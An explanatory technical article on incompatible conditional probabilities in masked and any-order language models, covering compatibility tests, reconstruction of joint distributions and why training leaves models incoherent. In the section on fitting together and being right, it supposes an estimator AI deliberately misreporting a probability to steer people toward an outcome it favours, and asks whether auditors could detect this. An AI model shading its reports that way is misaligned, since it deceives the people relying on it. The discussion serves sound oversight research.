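# Incompatible conditional probabilities in masked and any-order models, and whether incoherence is a sign of hidden objectives

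## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to fit together?

A set of conditional probabilities is compatible if a single joint distribution reproduces all of them, and incompatible if none does. The distinction comes from statistics. It became important in machine learning with networks that predict any part of their data from any other part, such as hidden words from visible ones, or a missing test result from the rest of a patient's record. Such a network makes a separate prediction for each query, and usually nothing in its construction makes the predictions compatible. A model is incoherent when its predictions for related queries are incompatible. Incoherence occurs in systems that have no goals of any kind, which complicates treating it as a sign of a hidden goal.

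### Two variables and one table

Take two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. X could be rain overnight and Y a wet pavement in the morning. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of their values, and the probabilities sum to 1:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| X = 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

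The totals at the edges are the marginal probabilities, which describe one variable and ignore the other: P(X=1) = 0.5 and P(Y=1) = 0.6. A conditional probability describes one variable once the value of the other is known. To get it, divide an entry by the total of its row or column. The table has four conditionals:

- P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8
- P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4
- P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3
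- P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

The chain rule reverses the division by multiplying a marginal probability by a conditional one to recover the joint probability. The probability that both variables are 1 is P(X=1) × P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Starting from Y gives P(Y=1) × P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The order doesn't matter because both products give the same entry in the table.

Now change one answer. Let P(X=1 | Y=1) be 0.6 instead of 2/3 and leave the other three alone. Each of the four is still a perfectly good probability, and 0.6 is not far from the old value. Yet no table of joint probabilities yields all four any more. (The proof needs a test for compatibility, which comes in the next section.)

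Statisticians had reasons to care whether conditional distributions fit together long before language models. A joint distribution is hard to picture, and people often find it easier to describe how one quantity varies while another stays fixed. Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, give the heights and weights of a population of women as an example. It is natural to assume that the distribution of heights at any given weight has a single peak, but the shape of the joint distribution is unclear. The book also compares a joint distribution to a relief map of a country, in which each conditional is a cross-section. Anyone who builds a model from conditionals has to check whether any joint distribution has all of them.

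Their definition for variables with finitely many values uses two tables. The first holds the probabilities of X given Y, so each of its columns sums to 1. The second holds the probabilities of Y given X, so each of its rows sums to 1. The two are compatible if there is a third table, of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, where dividing each entry by its column total gives the first table and dividing each entry by its row total gives the second. In the altered example, the first table's columns and the second table's rows still sum to 1, but no such third table exists.

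### Models that predict from left to right

A left-to-right language model, the kind behind GPT and most chatbots, takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The chain rule gives the probability of a whole sentence by multiplying the probability of each of its tokens given the ones before it, always in the same left-to-right order.

Multiplying the next-token probabilities together always gives a proper joint distribution over sequences of a given length. When we sum the products over every possible last token, the last factor drops out because the model's probabilities for that token sum to 1. The same happens with each earlier token, back to the first, so the total is 1. This is true whatever the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), so it holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained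 one. Recovering the next-token probabilities from the joint distribution by division gives the same ones that went in, so they are compatible by construction.

In *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, Young, Chen and You (2023) reach the same conclusion by counting. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^L possible sequences of length L, and a joint distribution over them has V^L − 1 free numbers because the probabilities must sum to 1. A left-to-right model supplies exactly that many. In the two-variable example, the three numbers are P(X=1), P(Y=1 | X=1) and P(Y=1 | X=0).

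Real texts have no fixed length, which creates one technical exception. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, study models that may never produce the symbol that ends a text. One of their toy models writes "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise moves on to "b", after which it can never stop. The finite strings then have a total probability of 0.1 / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3, and the endless strings have the remaining two thirds. The toy model still has a single distribution, but it covers endless strings as well as finite ones. Du and colleagues prove that for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the finite strings have a total probability of 1.

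A left-to-right model does not directly give the probability of a word given the words after it, but one can calculate it from the joint distribution. If the model predicts X first and then Y, P(X=1 | Y=1) is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3. With real text, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary for one missing word and over every combination of words for several, which soon requires too much computation. The alternative is to train a network to output these conditional probabilities directly.

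### Models that predict from anywhere

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the visible tokens on both sides. BERT, from 2018, is the classic example. Such a model gives P(Y | X) when Y is hidden and P(X | Y) when X is hidden. If X and Y each have two possible values, these conditionals contain four free numbers, but the joint probability table has only three.

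A masked model's predictions contain more free numbers than a joint distribution has, and the surplus grows with the length of the text. For a text of L tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, Young and colleagues count L × (V^L − V^(L−1)) free numbers in the predictions made with one token hidden at a time. When V is large, that is close to L times as many as a joint distribution has, or about 500 times as many for a passage of 500 tokens. Hiding more tokens at once adds still more.

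When several tokens are hidden at once, a masked model predicts each of them separately. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) point out in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* that these predictions define a joint distribution over the hidden tokens, but one that treats them as independent given the visible text, and words in a language are not independent in this way. If both X and Y are hidden, the model can at best return the marginals 0.5 and 0.6. Their product is 0.3, but the true probability that both are 1 is 0.4.

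An any-order model avoids the independence assumption by predicting the variables one after another, in whatever order the user picks. The main current kind is the masked diffusion language model, which starts from a fully hidden text and uncovers it step by step. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training objective of masked diffusion equals the average prediction loss over all possible orders. By the paper's count, a network that treats the visible tokens as an unordered set can be given n × 2^(n−1) different queries for n positions, one for each choice of a target and a set of visible positions. For ten positions, that is 5,120 queries. In a GPT-style network, the prediction can also depend on the order in which the visible tokens went in, which raises the count for ten positions to 9,864,100. Two of those queries may differ only in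 the order of the visible tokens and still produce different probabilities.

Once the user fixes an order, the argument for left-to-right models applies again and the products sum to 1. But different orders may give different joint distributions. Suppose an any-order model gives the four altered conditionals, along with marginal probabilities of 0.5 that X is 1 and 0.6 that Y is 1. If it predicts X first, the probability that both variables are 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If it predicts Y first, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, construct an example with a much larger gap, a two-word sentence that has a probability of 0.81 when predicted in one order and 0.01 in the other.

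Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, makes the general point that a masked model gives a distribution for each order of uncovering positions, and no single distribution need match all the orders. *DUEL* (2026) extends this from fixed orders to policies that choose which positions to uncover next; the same trained network gives a different distribution for each policy. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) notes that diffusion models can apply updates in any order even when their conditionals are incompatible.

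When the model uncovers one token at a time, all of these differences come from error in the model. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the chain rule to show that if every conditional were the true one, every order would produce the true joint distribution. But uncovering several tokens in one step brings back the independence assumption, along with the 0.3, even if the model's conditionals are perfect.

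Masked and any-order models are amortized estimators. An amortized estimator is a single network that learns to answer a whole family of probability queries directly, without computing each answer from an explicit joint distribution. It is called "amortized" because most of the computation happens during training, so each later query takes little computation. The data need not be text. Xue and colleagues mention an earlier system, Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy, that estimates the probability of any one variable given any subset of the others.

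The surplus of conditional probabilities makes incoherence possible in these models but not inevitable, and Young and colleagues call it only a prerequisite. For example, Wagner and colleagues describe a masked model whose probabilities are compatible because they all come from the same counts of how often each short run of words occurs in a corpus. They argue that a neural network trained on masked text has no mechanism to ensure this compatibility.

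The guarantee for left-to-right models also covers only the probabilities of token sequences, while people mostly use these models by asking questions in words. Two differently worded questions are different sequences, and a coherent distribution over sequences can still give them contradictory answers. Wagner and colleagues asked Llama 2, a left-to-right model from Meta, to fill in one missing word of a passage while ignoring another that the prompt described as corrupted. From such answers they computed the joint probability of two neighbouring words in two ways, starting once from each word. On text from Wikipedia, the two results differed systematically.

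### Fitting together and being right

A model's probabilities can be coherent, meaning consistent with each other, without being accurate about the world. A left-to-right network with random weights is coherent, but its predictions are useless. A model that gives 0.5 for all four conditionals in the example is also coherent, because those values follow from a table with 0.25 in every cell, but all four are wrong.

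Repairing a contradiction can make the answers worse. In the altered example, only P(X=1 | Y=1) is wrong. Lowering P(Y=1 | X=1) from 0.8 to 0.75 makes all four answers fit a single table, with 3/9 and 1/9 in its first row and 2/9 and 3/9 in its second, but now two answers are wrong instead of one. Torroba Hennigen and Kim got mixed results when they replaced the smaller BERT model's answers with those of the nearest joint distribution over pairs of words. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the actual words better. For randomly chosen pairs, perplexity fell from 11.22 to 10.76 on sentences from the SNLI dataset but rose from 4.88 to 5.00 on summaries of news articles.

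The true conditionals all come from a single joint distribution, so if a model's answers are incompatible, at least one of them must be wrong. An observer can detect this without knowing any of the true probabilities, but can't tell which answer is wrong. Someone who saw only the four altered numbers would have no reason to suspect the 0.6 rather than the 0.8.

For safety, some researchers want AI systems that only estimate probabilities and pursue no aims of their own, as in the Scientist AI proposal. One worry is that such a system could come to favour certain outcomes anyway and bias its answers towards them. Suppose people are going to act on P(X=1 | Y=1), and the system reports 0.6 instead of its best estimate, 2/3, because the lower figure will lead them to the decision it favours. Unless it adjusts its other answers to match, the four answers contradict each other, and an auditor could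 notice this without knowing the true table. But a network with no preferences would produce the same four numbers if its training happened to leave one answer slightly off.

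## How can one tell whether a set of conditionals has a joint distribution?

One way is to try to build the joint distribution. In the rain and pavement example, P(Y=1 | X=1) is 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) is 0.4, so only the marginal P(X=1) is missing. Each of the other two answers determines its value through Bayes' rule. P(X=1) must be 1/2 for P(X=1 | Y=0) to be 0.25, and also for P(X=1 | Y=1) to be 2/3, as in the original table. But if P(X=1 | Y=1) is changed to 0.6, it requires P(X=1) to be 3/7. P(X=1) can't be both 1/2 and 3/7, so no joint distribution gives all four answers after the change.

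The same search works for larger tables. *An alternative approach for compatibility of two discrete conditional distributions* (Ghosh and Nadarajah, 2017) treats the marginal probabilities of X as unknowns, with one linear equation for each cell. The conditionals are compatible if the equations have a solution with no negative entries and at least one positive entry. Linear programming can check this.

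### The Arnold–Press condition

In 1989 Barry Arnold and James Press published a condition that involves only the conditionals. Arnold and colleagues restate it and remark that it may be much older. It has two parts:

- The table for X given Y and the table for Y given X have their zeros in the same cells.
- In every other cell, the ratio P(X=x | Y=y) / P(Y=y | X=x) equals u(x) × v(y), where u depends only on x and v only on y.

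If a joint distribution exists, the first conditional is P(x,y) / P(y) and the second is P(x,y) / P(x). Their ratio is P(x) / P(y), which has the required form. Conversely, if the ratio splits into u and v, scaling u to sum to 1 gives a marginal for X. Multiplying this marginal by the conditionals for Y given X gives a joint distribution with both sets of conditionals.

The example has these ratios:

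| | Original, Y = 1 | Original, Y = 0 | Altered, Y = 1 | Altered, Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.833 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| X = 0 | 0.833 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

If the ratio splits into a row factor times a column factor, moving from one column to the next must multiply both rows by the same number. In the original, moving from Y = 0 to Y = 1 multiplies both rows by 2/3. In the altered version, it multiplies the top row by 0.6 and the bottom row by 0.8.

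When the variables can take infinitely many values, u must also have a finite total. Arnold and colleagues give a continuous example in which the ratio is y/x. This splits into y and 1/x, but 1/x has an infinite total over the positive numbers, so no proper joint distribution exists.

### The odds-ratio test

For two yes-or-no variables without zeros, the condition comes down to comparing two numbers. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Write P(x,y) for the joint probability that X = x and Y = y. When X is 1, the odds of Y = 1 are P(1,1) / P(1,0), because P(X=1) cancels. When X is 0, they are P(0,1) / P(0,0). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

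P(1,1) × P(0,0) / (P(1,0) × P(0,1))

Now swap the variables. The odds of X = 1 are P(1,1) / P(0,1) when Y is 1 and P(1,0) / P(0,0) when Y is 0, and dividing one by the other gives the same expression. A joint distribution therefore has a single odds ratio, which one can calculate from either set of conditionals:

- Y given X, in both versions: (0.8 / 0.2) / (0.4 / 0.6) = 6
- X given Y, original: (2/3 ÷ 1/3) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 6
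- X given Y, altered: (0.6 / 0.4) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 4.5

The original passes because it gives 6 in both directions, and the altered answers fail because they give 6 and 4.5. The test needs no marginal probabilities, so it suits a model that outputs only conditional probabilities.

With more than two values per variable, one runs the test on the four cells formed by two values of X and two of Y. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, proves that strictly positive conditionals are compatible exactly when every such set of four passes. Young and colleagues use this test on masked language models. For example, they place "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs" at the start of the same sentence. The model predicts each word in a pair from the other, and the resulting probabilities should satisfy the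 four-cell equation.

A single failed test proves that the conditionals are incompatible, but passing one test proves very little because there are so many. For two positions and a vocabulary of V tokens, there are (V − 1)² independent tests, or about 900 million if V is 30,000, even with the rest of the text held fixed.

Emerson shows that no fast test for compatibility is likely to work in general. The proof turns a logical formula into two conditional distributions. Both are uniform, except that the distribution of Y given X is slightly uneven for inputs that make the formula false. The two are compatible exactly when the formula is true for every input, and nobody knows a fast way to decide that for large formulas (the problem is co-NP-complete). Emerson concludes that we must expect some incoherence from models that are both flexible and fast to compute. These worst-case results don't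 show whether contradictions are hard to find in an ordinary trained network, or how large they will be.

### What zeros change

The four-cell test can break down when some probabilities are zero. Emerson reproduces a counterexample from Arnold and Gokhale (1998), in *Distributions most nearly compatible with given families of conditional distributions*. Each cell below lists the probability of Y given X, then that of X given Y:

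| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0, 0 |
| X = 2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 2/3 |
| X = 3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 |

The zeros match, as the Arnold–Press condition requires. Every choice of two rows and two columns includes a zero, so both sides of the four-cell equation are zero and the test passes. But the conditionals are incompatible, and a walk through the table shows why:

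- In row 1, P(1,1) = P(1,2). In column 2, P(1,2) is twice P(2,2).
- In row 2, P(2,2) = P(2,3). In column 3, P(2,3) is twice P(3,3).
- In row 3, P(3,3) = P(3,1). In column 1, P(3,1) is twice P(1,1).

Together, these make P(1,1) equal to eight times itself. P(1,1) must therefore be zero, which makes every other cell zero too. Emerson proves that when the zeros match, the conditionals are compatible if the ratios multiply to 1 around every closed loop of this kind, however long. The long loops make the problem even harder for large models.

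Compatibility can also mean two different things when some probabilities are zero. Suppose rain and pavement each have a third value, "not recorded", and each is unrecorded exactly when the other is. The four altered answers for the recorded values stay the same. A joint distribution that puts all its probability on "not recorded" for both variables contradicts none of these conditionals, because the altered answers all depend on events with zero probability. Emerson calls such conditionals weakly compatible. Strong compatibility, which the Arnold–Press condition tests, also rules out contradictions in cases where the joint distribution assigns zero probability.

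Even compatible conditionals may not determine a unique joint distribution. If two binary variables X and Y are always equal, P(1,1) can be any number from 0 to 1, with the remainder going to P(0,0). The zeros split the table into two blocks, and the conditionals don't determine how the probability is divided between them. *Compatibility of Finite Discrete Conditional Distributions* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2010) reorders the rows and columns of the ratio table to reveal such blocks. If every cell is positive, there is only one block and at most one joint distribution.

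Language models mostly avoid these problems because their last step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero, except through rounding.

### Rebuilding the joint from a reference point

If the conditionals are compatible and positive, a construction from Julian Besag's 1974 paper on spatial statistics recovers the joint distribution. It works because when two combinations of values differ in only one variable, the ratio of their joint probabilities equals the ratio of that variable's conditional probabilities. For example, P(0,1) / P(0,0) equals P(Y=1 | X=0) / P(Y=0 | X=0), since P(X=0) cancels.

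Take X = 0, Y = 0 as the reference point and give it a weight of 1. To reach any other combination, change Y first, if it needs changing, and then X, multiplying by the ratio at each step. With the original conditionals:

- (0,0) has weight 1.
- (0,1) has weight 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.
- (1,0) has weight 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3.
- (1,1) has weight 2/3 × (2/3 ÷ 1/3) = 4/3.

The weights add up to 10/3. Dividing each by that total gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, which is the original table.

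With the altered answers, the last weight becomes 2/3 × (0.6 / 0.4) = 1, the total becomes 3, and P(1,1) comes out as 1/3. A different reference point or a different order of changes gives something else:

| Route | P(1,1) | Answer that the joint changes |
|---|---|---|
| Y first, starting from X = 0 | 0.333 | Y = 1 given X = 1, from 0.8 to 0.75 |
| Y first, starting from X = 1 | 0.375 | Y = 1 given X = 0, from 0.4 to 0.47 |
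| X first, starting from Y = 0 | 0.400 | X = 1 given Y = 1, from 0.6 to 0.67 |
| X first, starting from Y = 1 | 0.343 | X = 1 given Y = 0, from 0.25 to 0.20 |

Each route uses three of the four answers, so the joint distribution it produces matches those three exactly and disagrees only with the fourth. The third route recovers the original table only because the answer it leaves out happens to be the wrong one.

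For a longer text, as Torroba Hennigen and Kim describe, one starts from a reference text and replaces its words one by one with those of the target text. Each step multiplies the running product by the ratio of the new word's probability to the old word's, given the half-converted text around them. Compatible conditionals give the same result for any reference text. The construction needs positive probabilities because a step through an impossible half-converted text would leave a ratio undefined. Green (2011), in *Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010*, describes Besag's assumption as essentially that any combination of values realisable locally is realisable globally. The final division by the total is also difficult in practice, because the total is a sum over every possible text of that length. Torroba Hennigen and Kim therefore applied the construction only to pairs of words.

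### Finding the nearest joint

When no joint distribution fits the conditionals, one can look for the closest one, with distance usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, which is also the average extra log loss from predicting those outcomes with q instead of p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ.

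Let q stand for the model's conditionals and m for a candidate joint distribution. Arnold and Gokhale choose the m that minimises the sum of KL(q ‖ m) over all contexts, where a context is a value of the variable being conditioned on. The example has four contexts (X = 1, X = 0, Y = 1 and Y = 0), and each counts equally. Torroba Hennigen and Kim set out the algorithm for two variables. It starts from a uniform table and repeatedly replaces each cell with a number proportional to

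[q(x | y) + q(y | x)] / [1/m(x) + 1/m(y)]

until the table stops changing. For the altered answers it settles at P(1,1) = 0.359, with a total divergence of about 0.0021 (in natural logarithms).

The inconsistency score comes from work on probabilistic dependency graphs. Such a graph is a collection of conditional distributions that may contradict each other, each with a weight β for the modeller's confidence in it. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, measures how badly a joint distribution m fits the collection by adding up, over the conditionals q(Y | X) in it,

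β × E_m KL(m(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | X))

where E_m is the average over the values of X, weighted by their probability under m. The inconsistency score is the infimum of this sum over all joint distributions m, or in plain terms the smallest misfit that any joint distribution can achieve. (Richardson also derives several standard training losses from the same score.) Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, suggest thinking of β as the effective number of independent reports that support a conditional.

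With every β equal to 1, the altered answers have a score of about 0.0010, and the minimum is at P(1,1) = 0.356. The two methods give very similar compromises:

| | Y = 1 given X = 1 | Y = 1 given X = 0 | X = 1 given Y = 1 | X = 1 given Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| Arnold and Gokhale | 0.786 | 0.414 | 0.614 | 0.236 |
| Inconsistency score | 0.785 | 0.413 | 0.612 | 0.233 |

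Unlike Besag's construction, both methods spread the disagreement over all four answers. Both produce a joint distribution with an odds ratio of about 5.2, which is between 4.5 and 6. Numbers from the two methods are not on the same scale. The Arnold and Gokhale total is roughly double the score, mainly because it gives each of the four contexts a weight of 1, while in the score the weights of X = 1 and X = 0 add up to 1, as do those of Y = 1 and Y = 0.

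The methods differ in the direction of the divergence. KL(q ‖ m) becomes infinite if the joint distribution rules out an outcome that the model allows, and KL(m ‖ q) becomes infinite if the model rules out an outcome that the joint distribution allows. The direction hardly matters when the answers nearly agree, as they do here, but can matter a lot when the model is almost certain of something.

The weighting of contexts makes a bigger practical difference. In the version with "not recorded" as a third value, the Arnold and Gokhale total stays at 0.0021 because the four contradictory contexts count as much as before. The inconsistency score falls to zero because m can put all its probability on "not recorded", which gives the contradictory contexts no weight. A zero score therefore guarantees only weak compatibility when some conditionals contain zeros. If every conditional is strictly positive,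 the score can be zero only when m gives every context positive weight, so a zero score means that the conditionals are compatible.

Neither weighting is right for every purpose. Most possible contexts for a language model are strings that nobody would write, and equal weighting lets them dominate the total. With weighting by m, a contradiction about a rare event barely changes the score, even when that event is the one an auditor cares about. Raising β for the relevant conditional would help.

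Both methods require too much computation to apply to every query a large model can answer. Samiei and colleagues note that computing the inconsistency score is NP-hard in general, though it becomes manageable when the variables are linked in a simple enough pattern. Richardson proves that adding conditionals, or raising confidence in them, can never lower the score, so the score for a set of queries is a lower bound on the score for any larger set that contains it. For the same reason, the scores of two models can be compared fairly only if both models answered the same queries and those queries were given the same weights.

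Arnold and colleagues also describe a simpler measure that needs no logarithms. If m is the joint distribution and q(x | y) is the model's answer, m(x,y) should equal q(x | y) × m(y), and the same should hold with X and Y swapped. They look for the joint distribution that minimizes the largest error in these equations, which is a standard linear programming problem. For the altered answers, the smallest achievable error is 0.007, again with P(1,1) at 0.356.

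### Sampling when no joint exists

Gibbs sampling is a standard way to sample from a joint distribution using only its conditionals. One starts with any values, draws a new Y from its distribution given the current X, then a new X given the new Y, and keeps alternating. If the conditionals are compatible and strictly positive, the distribution of the samples converges to the joint distribution. The same procedure can be run on incompatible conditionals, where it is called pseudo-Gibbs sampling. Kuo and Wang (2024), in *The Gibbs Sampler Revisited from the Perspective of Conditional Modeling*, treat it as a generalisation of the Gibbs sampler. It is also used in dependency networks and in methods for filling in missing data.

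Two equations describe the long run for the altered answers. Let r be the probability that X is 1 after an X update, and s the probability that Y is 1 after a Y update. Each update gives one in terms of the other:

- s = 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r)
- r = 0.6s + 0.25(1 − s)

The solution is r ≈ 0.4535 and s ≈ 0.5814. Immediately after a Y update, the probability that both variables are 1 is r × 0.8 ≈ 0.363. Immediately after an X update, it is s × 0.6 ≈ 0.349. The sampler therefore keeps alternating between two joint distributions instead of converging to one. With the original answers, both products are 0.4.

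The odds ratio is 6 after a Y update and 4.5 after an X update, so each update imposes its own conditionals on the pair. The marginal probabilities stay at about 0.453 for X and 0.581 for Y, so tracking only how often it rained would not reveal the difference. Wang and Kuo prove that pseudo-Gibbs sampling with several variables converges for every fixed order of updates, and that orders that are rotations of each other give the same single-variable probabilities. They also find that the long-run distributions have as many free parameters as the conditionals. Here, the two long-run tables have three free parameters each but share two marginals, which leaves four.

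Choosing at random which variable to update removes the alternation. If a coin flip decides whether to update X or Y, the long-run distribution is the average of the two tables, with P(1,1) at 0.356. In this example, that average equals the table from the linear programming method. *Gibbs ensembles for nearly compatible and incompatible conditional models* proposes a more general use of Gibbs sampling to search for the joint distribution that deviates least from a set of conditionals.

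A distribution is stationary if one full round of updates leaves it unchanged. Arnold and colleagues note that one always exists when the variables have finitely many values, whether or not the conditionals are compatible. It is unique if the chain of samples can't get trapped in separate parts of the table, which strictly positive conditionals guarantee. If X and Y always equal each other, for example, the chain never leaves its starting value, so the outcome depends on where it starts.

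If the variables can take infinitely many values, there may be no stationary distribution. Suppose X and Y are whole numbers. Given X, Y always equals X, and given Y, X is equally likely to be Y or Y + 1. The samples then drift upwards for ever.

A masked language model with a softmax output gives every token positive probability at every update, and there are finitely many possible texts of a fixed length. Pseudo-Gibbs sampling from the model therefore converges whether or not its conditionals are compatible, so convergence is not evidence of coherence. Comparing the long-run distributions after different updates does test for compatibility. For two variables, Arnold and colleagues show that the long-run distribution after an X update matches the one after a Y update only if the conditionals are compatible.

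## Why does training for accuracy leave conditionals incompatible?

A masked model's predictions contain more free numbers than a joint distribution does, so they can contradict each other. Each extra number adds one equation that the predictions must satisfy to be compatible. Two binary variables have one equation, which requires the two odds ratios to match. Three binary variables have five, because the predictions contain 12 free numbers (one for each variable in each of its four contexts) and a joint distribution has 7.

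The eight combinations of values of three binary variables correspond to the corners of a cube. Each of the twelve edges joins two combinations that differ in a single variable, and one conditional fixes the ratio of their probabilities. Each of the six faces is a four-cell test. If the conditionals pass any five of these tests, they also pass the sixth, so only five are independent.

The number of equations grows quickly. Taguchi uses a system of six positions and four symbols, small enough that all 4,096 sequences can be listed. Its conditionals contain 18,432 free numbers, which must satisfy 14,337 equations to be compatible.

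If someone chose all these numbers independently at random, the equations would almost never hold. But a network computes them all from the same weights, so they aren't independent. The smaller BERT model has 110 million weights, while the conditionals for just two positions in a fixed sentence, with a vocabulary of 30,000, contain 1.8 billion free numbers. The network can therefore produce only a small part of all possible sets of conditionals, and we can't tell from these counts whether the sets in that part are compatible.

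In some models, the conditionals are always compatible. The Ising model, from physics, is a joint distribution in which every pair of variables has an interaction strength J. Rain adds J to the log odds of a wet pavement, and a wet pavement adds the same J to the log odds of rain, so the odds ratio is e^J in both directions for any value of J. (The original table has J = ln 6.) A transformer has no such shared number. It computes the two predictions in separate passes, and nothing forces the influence of X on Y to match the influence of Y on X.

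### What the training objective rewards

Masked training minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct hidden token. Suppose the model sees a wet pavement and has to predict whether it rained. The true probability is 2/3. If the model answers q, its average loss is

−(2/3) ln q − (1/3) ln(1 − q)

This average loss is smallest at q = 2/3, where it equals 0.637, compared with 0.646 at q = 0.6. In general, the average loss in a context is the entropy of the true conditional p, which no model can reduce, plus the divergence KL(p ‖ q) of the model's answer q from p. Torroba Hennigen and Kim derive this for masked training with any random choice of hidden positions. The training loss then averages the divergences over masks and contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. The true conditionals reduce every divergence to zero, and they are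 compatible because they come from one joint distribution. A masked model that reaches the minimum is therefore coherent on every query that training covers.

McAllester (2022) points out in *Masked Language Modeling (MLM) Gibbs Sampling and Pseudo-Likelihood* that, with one hidden token per text, the training objective is the same as the pseudolikelihood objective Julian Besag proposed in 1975. The pseudolikelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given all the others. McAllester adds that a network able to represent any function would have the true conditionals at the optimum. *DELA* (2026), on learning to edit text with diffusion language models, proves that matching all the one-token conditionals is then enough to recover the joint distribution if every probability is positive. Like Besag's construction, the proof changes one token at a time. It also assumes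 that the model's conditionals are compatible, which is true at the optimum but not guaranteed for a model that falls short of it.

In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) instead call incompatibility "an intrinsic structural artifact of the pseudo-likelihood training objective". Their evidence is that five masked models all failed the four-cell test, while GPT-2 passed it exactly. However, GPT-2 differs from the masked models in architecture as well as objective, and it would pass even with random weights.

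A better comparison would keep the objective and change the model. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024) trained an Ising model with pseudolikelihood in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, though for a different purpose. An Ising model's conditionals are compatible at every step of training, however inaccurate they are. So pseudolikelihood alone can't cause incoherence. The model must also be able to produce incompatible conditionals, and its training must not reach the minimum of the loss.

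### Five ways to fall short

The most obvious reason for falling short is finite data. Sampling error makes answers wrong, but it doesn't have to make them incompatible. Suppose a forecaster records two separate sets of 100 mornings from the original table:

| | Rain, wet | Rain, dry | No rain, wet | No rain, dry | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 mornings | 43 | 8 | 17 | 32 | 10.1 |
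| Second 100 mornings | 38 | 11 | 22 | 29 | 4.6 |

If all four conditionals come from the first set, every one is wrong. For example, P(Y=1 | X=1) comes out as 43/51, or 0.84, instead of 0.8. But the four conditionals are compatible, because dividing the counts by 100 gives a joint distribution. The masked model that Wagner and colleagues describe, which uses counts of short runs of words, is always coherent for the same reason.

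Now suppose the forecaster estimates Y given X from the first set and X given Y from the second. The odds ratios are 10.1 and 4.6, so the conditionals are incompatible. Masked training partly shares this problem. Each time a text comes up, training hides a random selection of its tokens, so the model learns to answer different queries from different random samples. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat the number of texts and the number of masks per text as separate sources of error. If training covered every mask of every text, a fully flexible network would reproduce the training set's conditionals, which are compatible wherever the training set determines them, even if the set is too small to represent the language well.

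Limited capacity causes incoherence even with unlimited data. Suppose a very small network has to give the same answer to "wet pavement, given rain" and "rain, given wet pavement". The true values are 0.8 and 2/3. The shared answer with the lowest loss is 8/11, or 0.727, which is their average weighted by how often each context occurs. If the other two answers are exactly right, the odds ratios are 4 and 8 instead of 6 and 6. Nothing went wrong with the data or the optimisation, and the network has only three adjustable numbers, as many as a joint distribution. It is incoherent because it shares the wrong thing. (The Ising model also has three adjustable numbers for this pair, but it shares the interaction strength.)

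Optimisation is also incomplete in practice. Each training step improves the predictions for some masked texts and, because the weights are shared, shifts the predictions for others. Training stops when the budget runs out or progress becomes slow. The altered answers in the running example could come from a model that started at 0.5 on every query and reached the true value on three, but only 0.6 on the fourth.

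Some queries hide a combination of positions that is rare or absent in training. BERT's training hides 15% of the words in a block of text, as McAllester notes, or about 15 words in a block of 100, while a compatibility test usually hides one or two. Random masking can hide adjacent words, so Wagner and colleagues argue that their two-word queries match the way masked models are trained, but in a long passage it will hardly ever hide only those two. The loss gives no weight to a pattern that never occurs, so the answers depend on how the network happens to generalise from heavier masking.

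The same applies to contexts that the data never contain. Torroba Hennigen and Kim limit their result to observed contexts, and most possible texts never occur. A four-cell test can easily include contexts absent from the data, because it swaps words in a real sentence and uses every combination. In one experiment, Wagner and colleagues put two-word phrases from fiction into a fixed template, which gave sentences that were mostly grammatical but meaningless. Masked models' estimates from the two prediction orders disagreed more on these sentences than on real text.

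Repeated sampling can take a model even further from its training data. Sana and colleagues let BERT rewrite sentences one randomly chosen token at a time, and one run stayed near a sentence about "ornamental guacamole" served with boiled cigars for about 8,000 steps. Training probably had no direct influence on BERT's predictions there.

These five causes are ordinary features of fitting a flexible model to limited text, and none involves a preference about outcomes. All five can affect the same network at once.

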